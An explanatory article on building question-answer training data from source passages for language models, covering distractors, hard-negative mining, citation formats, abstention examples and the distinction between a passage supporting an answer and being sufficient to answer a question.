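# Generating question-answer training data from source passages with language models: grounding, unanswerable questions and "I don't know" answers

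## What question-answer data built from passages is, and what it is used for

Question-answer data built from passages is training material for language models, with questions and usually answers written by another language model. A developer cuts existing text, such as Wikipedia articles or technical manuals, into short source passages. One language model, the generator, receives a passage and writes questions about it with their answers. The developer then trains another model, the student, on the results. Many projects add a judge, a model that checks the generated pairs or scores the student's answers. A single model can fill more than one of these roles. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 wrote each question and answer, then answered the question again from the passage, and the pair stayed in the data only if the two answers matched.

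The method is most appealing in fields with plenty of text but few questions about it, such as telecommunications. In *It's All Training* (2026), a team from the French company Pleias and several universities turned about 93 million tokens (word fragments) of technical standards and Wikipedia text into about 460 million tokens of generated exercises. Fine-tuning a small model on these exercises raised its score on a test of telecom questions from 41.6% to 56.7%.

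### A worked example

Take three passages, invented for illustration, about two ferries that do not exist:

> [1] The Halvik ferry began service in 1987 and carries 140 passengers.
>
> [2] In 2019 its diesel engines were replaced with batteries, and the crossing takes 22 minutes.
>
> [3] The Torsund ferry carries 210 passengers and runs on diesel.

A generator that receives passage [1] might produce the question "How many passengers does the Halvik ferry carry?" A complete training record contains that question, the passages the student will receive, and the answer it should give. The table shows this record beside one whose correct answer is "I don't know".

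| Part of the record | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages | [1], [2] and [3], in full | [1], [2] and [3], in full |
| Question | How many passengers does the Halvik ferry carry? | How much did the battery conversion cost? |
| Target answer | 140 [1] | I don't know. |

Passage [1] is the gold passage for the passenger question because the question came from it and it contains the answer. Passage [3] is a distractor, a passage that appears alongside the gold one but doesn't answer the question. It is also a hard negative, because it resembles the gold passage closely enough to mislead. A student that only looks for a number next to the word "passengers" may well return 210.

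None of the three passages contains a price, so the cost question is unanswerable from them, even if the ferry's owner published one elsewhere. The target answer is therefore an abstention, which many papers call a refusal.

Real data looks much like this. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, trained two small models on examples made up of numbered sources, a question, and an answer that quotes the source behind each statement. In one of their test items, the question is about the opening hours of a county tax office, and only source 3 of the three provided contains them.

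### Three uses of a generated pair

Models are usually trained on such records by supervised fine-tuning. This starts with a model that can already predict text and adjusts its weights to make the target response to each prompt more probable, without checking whether that response is true.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a way of using a model after it has been trained. When a question arrives, a search component picks a few passages from a large collection, the system places them in the prompt, and the model answers from them. For example, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each, from which the search component had to pick perhaps 20 to 100.

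Open-book training prepares a student for this situation by keeping the passages in the prompt. It raises the probability $p(a \mid q, P)$ of the answer $a$ given the question $q$ and the passages $P$. In the ferry record, the prompt contains all three passages and the student learns to produce "140 [1]". The developer mainly wants the student to learn to find the right passage, ignore [3], cite [1], and abstain when the answer is absent; learning the fact itself hardly matters. Langlais and colleagues assembled 3.1 million examples for this purpose, each with between one and ten excerpts.

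In closed-book training the developer removes the passages and raises $p(a \mid q)$ instead. The prompt is now the question alone and the target is plain "140", since a citation would point at nothing. The generator had the passage in view when it wrote the answer, but the student has to store the fact in its weights and recall it later. This stored knowledge is called parametric knowledge. Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PAQ*, trained a model called BART in this way on 65 million pairs generated from Wikipedia. It beat comparable closed-book models by 5%, yet it trailed a system that simply looked up the most similar stored question by more than 15%. Storing that many facts in the weights of a 2021 model worked a good deal less well than keeping them in a file. (Training on facts the student lacks also raises difficulties of its own.)

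The third use is to train the search component, and for this the answer is unnecessary. The training pair consists of the question and its gold passage. In the design of Karpukhin and colleagues, one network turns the question into a list of numbers, a vector, and another does the same for the passage. The score $\mathrm{sim}(q,p)$ is the dot product of the two vectors. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p_j^-)}}$$

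where $p^+$ is the gold passage and each $p_j^-$ is a passage that should score lower. Most of these negatives are the gold passages of other questions in the same training batch. One more comes from a keyword search: it shares many words with the question but does not contain the answer. For the Halvik question, [1] would be $p^+$ and [3] an excellent negative. As few as 1,000 human-written questions were enough for this method to beat BM25, the standard keyword-ranking formula, on questions from real Google searches. Most specialised collections do not come with even 1,000 questions, which is why developers generate them.

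One set of generated questions can serve more than one purpose. *It's All Training* uses the same questions once without passages, for memorisation, and again with up to ten passages and a cited answer, so that the student also practises answering from passages.

### Why a question can suit one use and not another

Closed-book and search training both need self-contained questions, whose meaning is clear to someone who has not seen the passage. Suppose the generator had left out the ferry's name and asked "How many passengers does the ferry carry?" With only passage [1] in the prompt, the question is clear and 140 is right, but if [3] is there too, two answers fit. In closed-book training, the student would learn to answer "140" when asked about the capacity of any ferry. A search model would learn to rank [1] above every other ferry passage in the collection for this question.

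Human writers make the same mistake. *SQuAD* (2016) contains more than 100,000 questions that paid crowdworkers wrote while looking at Wikipedia paragraphs. *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017) reports hand labels for 500 of these questions, of which 67.4% made sense alone. Another 22.6% needed the article's title. One example is "What individual is the school named after?", from the article on Harvard University. The other 10% needed the paragraph itself, as in "What was the first step in the reforms?" So about a third of the dataset is usable open-book but would be unfit for closed-book training as written.

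Lewis and colleagues addressed this problem with a stricter check. They had a filtering system answer each generated question by searching Wikipedia, without giving it the source passage, and kept the question-answer pair only if the system's answer matched the generated one. About 65 million of 279 million questions (23%) passed. Some of the others must have failed because the generated answer was wrong or the filtering system made a mistake, so the pass rate doesn't measure how many questions were unclear.

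A question's wording also matters, mainly for search. "In what year did the Halvik ferry begin service?" repeats most of the content words in the relevant part of [1]. That does no harm in closed-book training, but a search model can match such a question to its passage on shared words alone, which keyword search already does. Karpukhin and colleagues tested five datasets, and SQuAD was the only one on which BM25, a keyword search method, beat their trained model. BM25 put a passage containing the answer in the top twenty for 68.8% of SQuAD questions, against 63.2% for the trained model. On the Google questions, the trained model led by 78.4% to 59.1%. They suspected that SQuAD's question writers had reused words from the paragraphs they were shown. They also attributed the result to the small number of articles behind the dataset, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

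The battery question is useful for open-book training, where the right response is to abstain, but it causes different problems elsewhere. For search training, it has no gold passage, and pairing it with [2] would teach the search model to favor passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer. In closed-book training with "I don't know" as the target, it could teach a student model to disclaim something it does know, because abstaining was correct only with respect to the three passages provided.

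### From grammar rules to pretraining data

The earliest question generators used hand-written grammar rules to turn statements into questions. Du, Shao and Cardie (2017) pointed out in *Learning to Ask* that these questions often repeated the source sentence word for word, which made them very easy to answer. They replaced the rules with a neural network trained on about 70,000 sentence-question pairs from SQuAD, and human raters found the network's questions more natural and harder. SQuAD suited this purpose because the crowdworkers who wrote its questions were reminded to use their own words, and the interface disabled copy and paste.

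Researchers then began using generated data to improve question-answering models. In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) used three models in sequence. Given a passage on baseball's first modern World Series, the first model picked "1903" as a likely answer, the second wrote the question "when did the red sox first go to the world series", and the third answered that question from the passage. The pair was kept because the third model also answered 1903. Training on millions of such examples raised a question-answering model's exact-match score on SQuAD 2.0 from 78.7% to 81.2%, even though many of the examples were apparently wrong. In a small sample the researchers checked by hand, only 39% of the kept examples were correct, compared with 16% of the discarded ones. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020)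 used the same three steps, with GPT-2 writing the questions.

All these generators had to be trained on a large human-written dataset, and their questions followed its style. Prompting removed the need for such a dataset. In *InPars*, Bonifacio, Abonizio and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 three example documents, each with a matching question, followed by a new document for which it generated a question. They did this for 100,000 documents and kept the 10,000 questions to which GPT-3 had assigned the highest average probability.

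*Promptagator* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used at most eight examples, different for each search task, so that a collection of debates could yield counter-arguments instead of factual questions. Search models trained on the output beat strong systems trained on hundreds of thousands of human-labelled pairs. The method has changed little since. *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training* (2025) repeats it with open models on up to 100,000 documents per dataset, and *The Wisdom of Many Queries* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini on 80,000.

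By 2025, generated pairs were also being used in much earlier stages of training. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses a massive and varied body of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines mid-training as any phase between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. Mid-training uses less text and more specialised material. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) lists question-answer pairs written from existing text among the common kinds of mid-training data.

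About 14 billion of the 100 billion mid-training tokens for the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) were generated question-answer data. Three billion of these came from Wikipedia passages, using a generator whose instructions were partly based on those given to human annotators of reading-comprehension datasets. In a trial run, this Wikipedia data raised scores on a group of question-answering tests by nearly two points compared with web text alone. The gain was concentrated in the tests most like the data, which were reading-comprehension tests such as SQuAD.

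It is still unclear how much the question-answer form itself contributes. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a generator rewrite the same web text in different ways, mixed each version equally with ordinary web text, and trained small models from scratch. Question-answer pairs gave an average score of 14.58, against 13.77 for the best web dataset and 13.17 for condensed rewrites. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the paper on Steerling-8B, reports almost identical averages from mid-training on real web text (0.440) and on question-answer versions of it (0.441). Steerling-8B's developers chose the real text, which was slightly ahead on knowledge and mathematics.

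Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, offer a possible reason for the mixed results. When they replaced some paraphrases of a document with textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer threads, keeping the total amount of text the same, larger student models retained more. The three formats worked about equally well. The benefit may therefore come from explaining the material in a new way, which questions and answers are one convenient way to do.

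*It's All Training* goes furthest so far, training models from the start on generated text alone. Its 600-million-parameter model beat two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after those two had extra fine-tuning. Niklaus and colleagues also tested this Pleias dataset, which scored only 10.03, well below the web text. The two comparisons used different baselines, student sizes and test formats, so neither refutes the other, but a developer choosing pretraining data should not rely only on Pleias's own result.

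## From numbered passages to a finished training record

A basic pipeline has seven steps. The developer cuts documents into passages, has a generator write a question from one passage, has it answer the question using only that passage, attaches a citation, adds distractors, numbers and shuffles the passages, and filters the results. Real projects merge or reorder these steps, and some of these changes affect what the student model can learn.

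### The seven steps, with the ferries

Passages should be about as long as those the search component will later return. For this reason, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) cut company filings into pieces of 400 to 600 tokens in *FinRAG-12B*, a paper on a question-answering model for banks. A software default can undo this choice by cutting passages short. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) adapted NVIDIA's Nemotron models to Greek in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, a typical passage came to about 1,034 tokens. The common limit of 512 tokens would have silently cut the end off roughly 87% of their training pairs.

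Cutting a document into passages also separates pronouns from what they refer to. Passage [2] of the ferry example starts "In 2019 its diesel engines", and only passage [1] identifies the ferry. If the shuffle later puts the Torsund passage directly before [2], the text given to the student will imply that the Torsund ferry switched to batteries in 2019, which is false. Putting the document's title at the start of every passage is a simple fix.

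The generator then receives one titled passage and a prompt. In outline, the prompt could read:

> You will receive one passage and the title of its document.
>
> 1. Write one question that the passage answers. Someone who has never seen the passage must understand the question, so name the person, place or thing it concerns.
> 2. Answer in one sentence or less, using only the passage.
> 3. Copy the exact words that support your answer.
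> 4. If the passage does not support a useful question, return NONE.
>
> Return the question, the answer and the copied words in separate fields.

For passage [1], a good generator returns the question "How many passengers does the Halvik ferry carry?", the answer "140", and the supporting text "carries 140 passengers". Many projects use one call for the question and another for the answer. The second call also tests the question, because a question the generator can't answer from its own gold passage is probably bad.

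The prompt omits the distractors at this stage. If it included the Torsund passage, the generator could copy 210 from it, which is the mistake the student should learn to avoid. Answering from one passage is much easier than finding the right passage among several, so even a mediocre generator can produce good targets for the harder task.

The developer now adds the other two passages and shuffles all three:

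> [1] Torsund ferry: The Torsund ferry carries 210 passengers and runs on diesel.
>
> [2] Halvik ferry: In 2019 its diesel engines were replaced with batteries, and the crossing takes 22 minutes.
>
> [3] Halvik ferry: The Halvik ferry began service in 1987 and carries 140 passengers.

The shuffle moved the gold passage to third place, so the target is now "140 [3]". If a script wrote the citation before the shuffle and never updated it, the student would be trained to cite the passage about the Torsund ferry instead.

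Simple code can do much of the filtering. It can check that the copied words occur in the gold passage, that the cited passage number exists, and that no two records contain the same question. It can also look for text from the tests that will later be used to score the student. Some errors need a judge to catch them. When Katerenchuk and colleagues incorporated a public set of ready-made records, they had a judge score each answer and discarded those that scored below 5.

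### Choosing the evidence before the question

In the basic version, the generator receives a whole passage and can ask about any part of it. If the citation only has to name that passage, it takes no extra work. But if it should name the supporting sentence, or if the answer draws on two passages, the supporting text has to be identified afterwards. Language models often do this badly. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski et al., 2025), Llama 70B was used to find the supporting sentences for questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions mostly need facts from two articles. Of the sentences it picked, 87.6% were right, but it found only 37.5% of those it should have picked.

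SynQA selects the evidence before the question is written. A script picks a random sentence from the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article, provided that the sentence links to another article. It follows the link, picks a sentence there, and may repeat this step once. Llama 70B receives only these sentences and their article titles. It writes a short question and answer, lists the sentences it used, and briefly explains how each one contributes. The finished record contains the sentences in their original articles, plus up to three distractors for each source article, chosen for their similarity to it.

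In the ferry example, the script might select the sentences about 1987 and 2019. The generator could then produce the question "How many years after entering service did the Halvik ferry switch to batteries?" The answer, 32, requires both passages, so it cites [2][3], their numbers in the shuffled order. A generator given only one of these passages could not have produced this question. The Greek dataset started from single passages, and all 30,903 of its cited answers cite exactly one passage.

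SynQA doesn't always follow its own principle. The generator may use only some of the sentences if the chain doesn't suit a two-step question. In a second part of the dataset, which imitates conversations, the generator receives a whole article, writes five to ten linked questions, and identifies the supporting sentences itself.

Radevski and colleagues used about a million SynQA records to train a small model, Llama 1B, to select the sentences that support a given answer to a question. They mainly compared SynQA with SYN-ATT, in which several language models voted on the supporting sentences for existing questions and answers from SQuAD and HotpotQA. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of selected sentences that are correct with the share of correct sentences that the model selected. QuAC and CoQA are conversational datasets whose questions were rewritten here to stand alone.

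| Model and training data | SQuAD | HotpotQA | QuAC | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, no extra training | 46.7 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| Llama 1B, SYN-ATT | 93.0 | 54.3 | 75.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 1B, SynQA | 96.1 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 1B, human labels from SQuAD and HotpotQA | 98.3 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 70B, no extra training | 95.5 | 52.5 | 88.7 | 79.8 |

The HotpotQA column gives the strongest support for choosing the evidence first. A vote among three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters scored 53.2 there, and the student trained on the voted labels scored almost the same. It seems to have learned the wrong labels along with the correct ones. The SynQA student scored far higher without training on any HotpotQA questions, and it beat the 70B model that generated its training data.

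However, the order of work was not the only difference, because SynQA also used different questions, different articles and a larger generator. Much of its lead on QuAC may come from the conversational part, which uses the older order. A fair test would run the same generator on the same articles in both orders, but Radevski and colleagues don't report one.

### Finding distractors that don't answer the question

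The student learns from a distractor only if the distractor could plausibly mislead it, so a passage about tax law would be no use for the passenger question. Developers therefore search their collection for near misses, a step called mining hard negatives. They usually use an embedding model, which searches by comparing vectors, and take passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's, as measured by cosine similarity. Kirouane and Petrocheilos searched only within the question's own field, so that a question about energy received distractors about energy. They also tried mining with BM25, which was better than their embedding model at finding the right passage but produced measurably worse negatives.

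The passages closest to a question are also the most likely to answer it, so using them as negatives risks labeling a correct passage as wrong. Training a search component on such a false negative pushes the correct passage away from its question. In an open-book record, the student loses credit for citing a passage that contains the answer.

*MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish search model, combines three guards. For each question, it retrieves the 100 closest documents out of about 550,000 and skips the first ten. It then drops any passage from the same document as the gold passage, and any whose cosine similarity to the question is above 0.95. It keeps seven of the rest, adding random documents if fewer than seven remain. The same-document rule would remove the 2019 Halvik passage. That makes sense when training a search component, since the passage is about the right ferry,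 but an open-book record can keep it because it doesn't give a passenger number.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos add another check, which they call "positive-wins". If mining returns a passage already recorded as a correct match for the question, they remove the negative copy. They found that mining produces such cases constantly.

Skipping a fixed number of results is crude because the number of passages that answer a question varies. A popular question may have more than ten, so some remain after the first ten results are skipped. An obscure one may have only one, and skipping ten results then discards the nine best distractors. *Ruri* (2024), on Japanese search models, takes negatives from ranks 30 to 100 and removes any document that contains the answer as text. For the Halvik question, that would remove every passage containing "140", including one about a pier 140 metres long.

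A similarity cap can be absolute, as in the Turkish model, or relative to the gold passage. *NV-Retriever* (2024) introduced a family of relative caps. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) uses one of them, keeping a candidate $d$ only if

$$s(q,d) < 0.95 \, s(q,p^+)$$

where $s$ is the similarity score, $q$ the question and $p^+$ the gold passage. The relative version seems safer to copy, because the meaning of an absolute score depends on the embedding model. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) tried a range of settings and got its best results with an absolute cap of 0.6, or a relative one of 90%. In a sample of the Greek data, the gold passages averaged 0.687 and the mined negatives 0.474. An absolute cap of 0.95 would have removed almost nothing there, while the 95% rule would put the cutoff for an average question at about 0.65.

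Of these guards, only *Ruri*'s text match checks whether a passage contains the answer. Suppose the collection holds a tourist brochure with the sentence "There is room for 140 on the boat to Halvik." The brochure is a different document, and its wording may differ enough to stay under the cap. Catching it requires a model that reads the question and the passage together. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, credits an earlier system, RocketQA, with introducing this check, using a slow but accurate scoring model. More recent projects use a language model.

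Results from Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, suggest that the problem is large. They used GPT-4o-mini to look for false negatives in seven widely used datasets and GPT-4o to recheck the ones it flagged. In MS MARCO, a large set of search questions, their counts show at least one false negative in 326,301 of 485,823 training examples, or 67% (the text gives 56%). MS MARCO's annotators had looked at only a few passages per question, and every passage they hadn't marked counted as a possible negative. In a dataset of scientific papers, the figure was about 3%.

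In *ARHN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an open model, Qwen3-32B, to search ten negative passages per question for an answer. On average, it reclassified 1.6 of them as correct passages and removed another 2.2 as doubtful. For a question about normal eye pressure, the gold passage gives a range of 12 to 21, while two of the supposed negatives give 10 to 21.

Training on the cleaned data raised a small search model's average score on 16 test sets from 0.508 to 0.521, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant passages near the top. A 95% relative cap reached 0.511. When the smaller Qwen3-8B checked the data, it flagged seven out of ten negatives, and the score fell to 0.501, lower than with no cleaning. Even the larger model agreed only modestly with human assessors (a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). So the check is worth running only with a fairly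 strong model, and the gain for search is small. Checking probably matters more for open-book data, where a second correct passage makes the single target citation wrong, but neither paper tested that.

### Varying the position and number of passages

Langlais and colleagues found their passages by running each generated question through BM25. The excerpt that had produced the question usually came back first, so a student model could have done well by always relying on source 1. They therefore shuffled the sources in half of the dataset and kept the original order in the other half, since a good search component tends to put the best passage first.

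Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the gold passage at a random position in every record. Before training, their model answered 31.9% of questions correctly when the gold passage came early, 29.4% when it was in the middle and 26.1% when it came late. After training, it answered 65.8% correctly with the passage early and 65.0% with it in the middle, and accuracy no longer fell steadily as the passage came later. They report no model trained on unshuffled records, so the shuffling may not fully explain the change.

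Katerenchuk and colleagues use a formula for where the gold passage lands. If the shortest list has $m$ passages and the longest has $n$, the probability of position $x$ is

$$p_x=\frac{1}{n-m+1}\left(\frac{1}{\max(x,m)}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where the denominators in the brackets go up by one each time. This is simpler than it looks. The same distribution results from choosing a list length at random between $m$ and $n$, then placing the gold passage anywhere in that list with equal probability. FinRAG's records have three to seven distractors, so the lists would run from four to eight passages. The gold passage then appears in each of the first four positions 17.7% of the time and in the eighth only 2.5%. It appears early more often only because the shorter lists have no late positions.

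The number of sources needs to vary between training records. In early tests, Langlais and colleagues trained a model on a fixed number of sources, and it largely lost the ability to handle fewer, sometimes inventing sources to make up the number. They then randomly dropped sources so that each record had between one and ten. They give no error rates for these tests, but the fix takes almost no work. Anyone copying it has to make sure the gold passage isn't dropped, since otherwise an answerable question becomes unanswerable without anyone noticing.

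The Greek records have only three to six passages each, while the test Kirouane and Petrocheilos used has 8 to 40. The trained model answered 76.5% of questions correctly with 8 passages and 59.3% with 40. Long lists are harder anyway, so the drop doesn't prove that short training lists hurt the model, but it would be a good reason to try longer ones.

### Three datasets in detail

| | Pleias-RAG | Greek Nemotron | FinRAG-12B, filings part |
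|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 3,126,691 | 40,000 | 16,773 |
| Passages per record | 1 to 10 | gold plus 2 to 5 | gold plus 3 to 7 |
| Source of other passages | BM25 results for the question | Mined hard negatives | Similar documents |
| Answer written from | All the sources | Gold passage only | Gold passage (see below) |
| Citation | Source number and quotation | One passage number | Passage numbers |

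Langlais and colleagues started from openly licensed text. About 1.2 million of the Pleias-RAG examples came from administrative documents, 740,000 from old books, 690,000 from scientific texts and 490,000 from the web, including Wikipedia. For each example, they took a random excerpt and had a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B write a query that the excerpt could answer. Some queries were ordinary questions, some resembled forum posts describing a problem, and some were just keywords. They then used BM25 to search a random pool of 100,000 excerpts (500,000 for Wikipedia) for sources. Often only the original excerpt and one or two others were useful, and the team wants to use larger pools in future.

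The larger Gemma 3 27B first wrote reasoning steps and answers with citations for 4,000 examples. The team removed invented citations and badly formatted answers, trained a 12B model on what was left, and had that model process all three million. They also translated the query in 5% of the examples and some of the sources in another 5%. To teach abstention, they gave about 5% an unrelated query.

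This generator reads every source before it answers, unlike the one in the seven-step version. If a second excerpt also answers the question, the generator can cite both, so the guards against false negatives matter less. But the generator now has to do the same job as the student, picking the right source from as many as ten, and the student may learn to repeat its mistakes.

The Greek dataset follows the seven steps most closely. Two large models wrote roughly three questions per passage, imitating examples from real users. Each question could ask only for details that appeared in its own passage. A third model, with 27 billion parameters, answered from the gold passage alone. If it couldn't, the record became an abstention example. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then added the hard negatives, placed the gold passage at a random position $p$, and set the target to the answer followed by $[p]$.

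They mixed these 40,000 records with about 207,000 general Greek examples, because training on the records alone would have damaged the model's other abilities. Judged correctness rose from 29.4% to 66.9%, and the share of responses in which the passages supported every claim rose from 25.2% to 84.5%. Both versions of the model received the same instructions to cite and abstain, so the instructions can't explain the change, but the general Greek data might explain some of it. The judge also belonged to the same model family as the generator that wrote the test, which could have affected the correctness score.

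The FinRAG-12B pipeline has five stages. Katerenchuk and colleagues cut annual and quarterly company filings into passages, then had open models such as Llama 3.3 70B write questions at four levels of difficulty. The easy ones ask for a stated fact, and the hardest require inference or knowledge of the field. The third stage rewrites the questions to resemble what bank customers type. The fourth produces a cited answer to the question as it was before rewriting, and the fifth adds the distractors.

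The paper is inconsistent about the fourth stage. Its main text describes an answer written from the gold passage, but the prompt in its appendix contains numbered sources and a hint about which one is gold. The hint is a sensible compromise because it lets the generator write the final citation number directly without having to find the right passage itself.

These 16,773 records make up about a sixth of FinRAG-12B's training data, and the published tests don't isolate their effect on the student. After training on all the data, a judge's average score for answer quality on 258 banking questions rose from 5.70 to 6.21 out of 10, but the citation score fell from 80.2 to 73.1 out of 100. Katerenchuk and colleagues attribute the fall to the untrained model's habit of citing many passages whether or not they are relevant. But the citation judge was instructed to score whether the citations are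 appropriate, so excess citations should have lowered the untrained model's score. The training may have made citation somewhat worse.

### Citing by number or by quotation

A number such as [3] is short, and code can compare it with the position of the gold passage. But the reader still has to search the whole passage, which is about 1,200 characters long in the Greek dataset. Langlais and colleagues had deployed systems of this kind in regulated industries and found that pointing to a source passage wasn't enough, because matching the answer to the source took too much effort. Their models give the source number and copy the supporting words. For the ferry question, the answer would be "140", followed by a reference to source 3 with the quote "carries 140 passengers".

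The quotation also helps the developer. It stays valid when the passages change order, and a text search shows whether the model made it up. But the student has to generate more text and copy it accurately.

Alternatively, the model can output only an identifier, and software can insert the matching text. Langlais and colleagues believe that Anthropic's citation feature, released in January 2025, works this way, though Anthropic hasn't documented it. The inserted text can't contain copying errors, but its precision depends on how the source was divided into passages. Langlais and colleagues found that the inserted text was sometimes a whole paragraph, whereas they could train their own models to shorten a quotation to the relevant part.

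More precise citations may help people check answers, as long as the citations are accurate. Radevski and colleagues asked 12 people to judge whether answers were correct. When the SynQA-trained model highlighted the supporting sentences, participants took 149 seconds per answer and were right 86.4% of the time, compared with 172 seconds and 84.1% without highlighting. Highlights from Llama 1B without SynQA training lowered accuracy to 77.3%. A study of 12 people is too small to be conclusive, but poor citations could well be worse than none.

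A quotation can also be true to its source and still accompany a false claim, as in two sample answers from the smaller Pleias model. One answers a question about the 2011 population of the village at the end of a road called the A5117. The model gives the right figure, 4,972, but first states that the village had a population of 5,117, a number it took from the road's name. The quotation attached to that claim correctly describes the road's route, which is all it covers, but it joins two sentences of the source into one, so a search for the exact words would reject it.

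The other question, in Italian, asks who first recorded the song "Act Naturally". The model answers Lennon–McCartney, although one of the passages it quotes says that Buck Owens and the Buckaroos recorded it first. Langlais and colleagues present this answer as a success. Its quotations are exact copies, so searching for them in the passages would not reveal the error.

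## When a passage supports an answer, and when it is enough to answer a question

A wrong answer can come with exact quotations, so a developer also needs to check whether the passages support the target answer. When the target is "I don't know", there is no answer to check, so the developer needs to check instead whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question.

### Support relates an answer to a passage

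*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a formal test of support called "attributable to identified sources". A statement $s$, read at time $t$, is attributable to a source text $P$ if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to $P$, $s$". In the ferry example, "The Halvik ferry carries 140 passengers" is attributable to passage [1], but "The Halvik ferry is the largest in the area" is not.

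The statement has to make sense on its own. A target answer of "140" doesn't, so whoever judges it must first use the question to expand it into "The Halvik ferry carries 140 passengers." Support can also depend on when the statement is read. For example, [1] supports "The Halvik ferry entered service more than 30 years ago" for a reader in 2026 but not for one in 2010.

Support can involve reasoning. In one example from the paper, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, and the statement is that he was 25 when it came out. The passage doesn't give his age, but the subtraction is easy and the statement counts as supported. In another example, the passage gives the running times of three films, and the statement gives the total length of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy,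 and Rashkin and colleagues list this as a difficult case because such knowledge varies from person to person. A developer needs a rule for these cases because a generator has a great deal of background knowledge that isn't in the passage.

Researchers also describe support as entailment. A passage entails a statement if anyone who accepts the passage has to accept the statement. A grounded answer needs support for every claim in it, so a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer ungrounded, as in "140, more than any other ferry on the fjord".

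### Sufficiency relates a question to a passage

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, defined the other relation. For a question $Q$ and a context $C$, meaning all the passages in the prompt,

$$(Q, C)\ \text{has sufficient context} \iff \exists A' : A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

"Plausible" here means that $A'$ is the right kind of answer, such as a location for a question about someone's birthplace. The formula alone is rather loose, since a good guess is also plausible. The explanation around it gives a stricter reading, which is the useful one for training data. The context must contain everything needed for a definitive answer, and it is insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

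The main difference between sufficiency and support is that the definition of sufficiency doesn't include a reference answer. If the generator wrote 210 as the target for the question about the Halvik ferry's passengers, the passages wouldn't support that target, but they would still be sufficient because [1] contains 140. The developer should correct the target rather than change it to "I don't know".

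Passages can also support a target that doesn't answer the question. If the target for the question about the cost of the battery conversion is "The Halvik ferry switched to batteries in 2019", the passages support every word but don't contain enough information to answer the question. An entailment check catches this only if it tests the statement as an answer to the question, rather than on its own.

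### Neither relation is the same as truth

If a misprint in passage [1] gave the capacity as 410, then 410 would be the supported answer and [1] would still be sufficient. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow a context to contain a wrong answer, partly because a system in use has no answer key and partly because dataset answer keys also contain errors.

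*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) shows how easily a passage that supports an answer can be mistaken for one that is enough to answer the question. Setiawan replaced the right answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same type. For example, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer" in a passage about who sang a particular song. The prompt contained the altered passage and four others without an answer. Three small models, told to abstain if the context was insufficient, still answered 41.6% of such questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted answer. When the prompt contained neither the original nor the altered passage, the models answered 3% of questions or fewer.

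Setiawan counts every answer to a doctored passage as a failure, but by the definitions above, the doctored passage is sufficient and "Anne Archer" is a grounded answer. The other passages don't contradict it, so a model could usually detect the swap only from memory. Someone building open-book records should not label such cases "I don't know", because that would teach the student to overrule its sources. Teaching it to detect bad sources is worthwhile, but requires records that contain some evidence that a source is wrong.

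### Facts the generator already knows

A true answer can also be ungrounded. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the question "When was Parasite's director born?" Suppose one passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another mentions an award in 2019. Neither gives his birth year, but a generator trained on Wikipedia may well have learned that it is 1969. If the generator writes that year as the target answer, the student is trained on a correct date that the passages don't support. After enough such records, the student may learn to supply dates whether or not the passages contain them, including for people and things it has no information about.

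The generator does this because it predicts each word from both the prompt and its own weights, and the output doesn't show which one a fact came from. The problem is worst with popular sources. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) reports that commercial models often guessed when a necessary passage was missing, despite instructions not to. Many of the guesses were the same each time, perhaps because the models had trained on the Wikipedia text that the test questions were based on.

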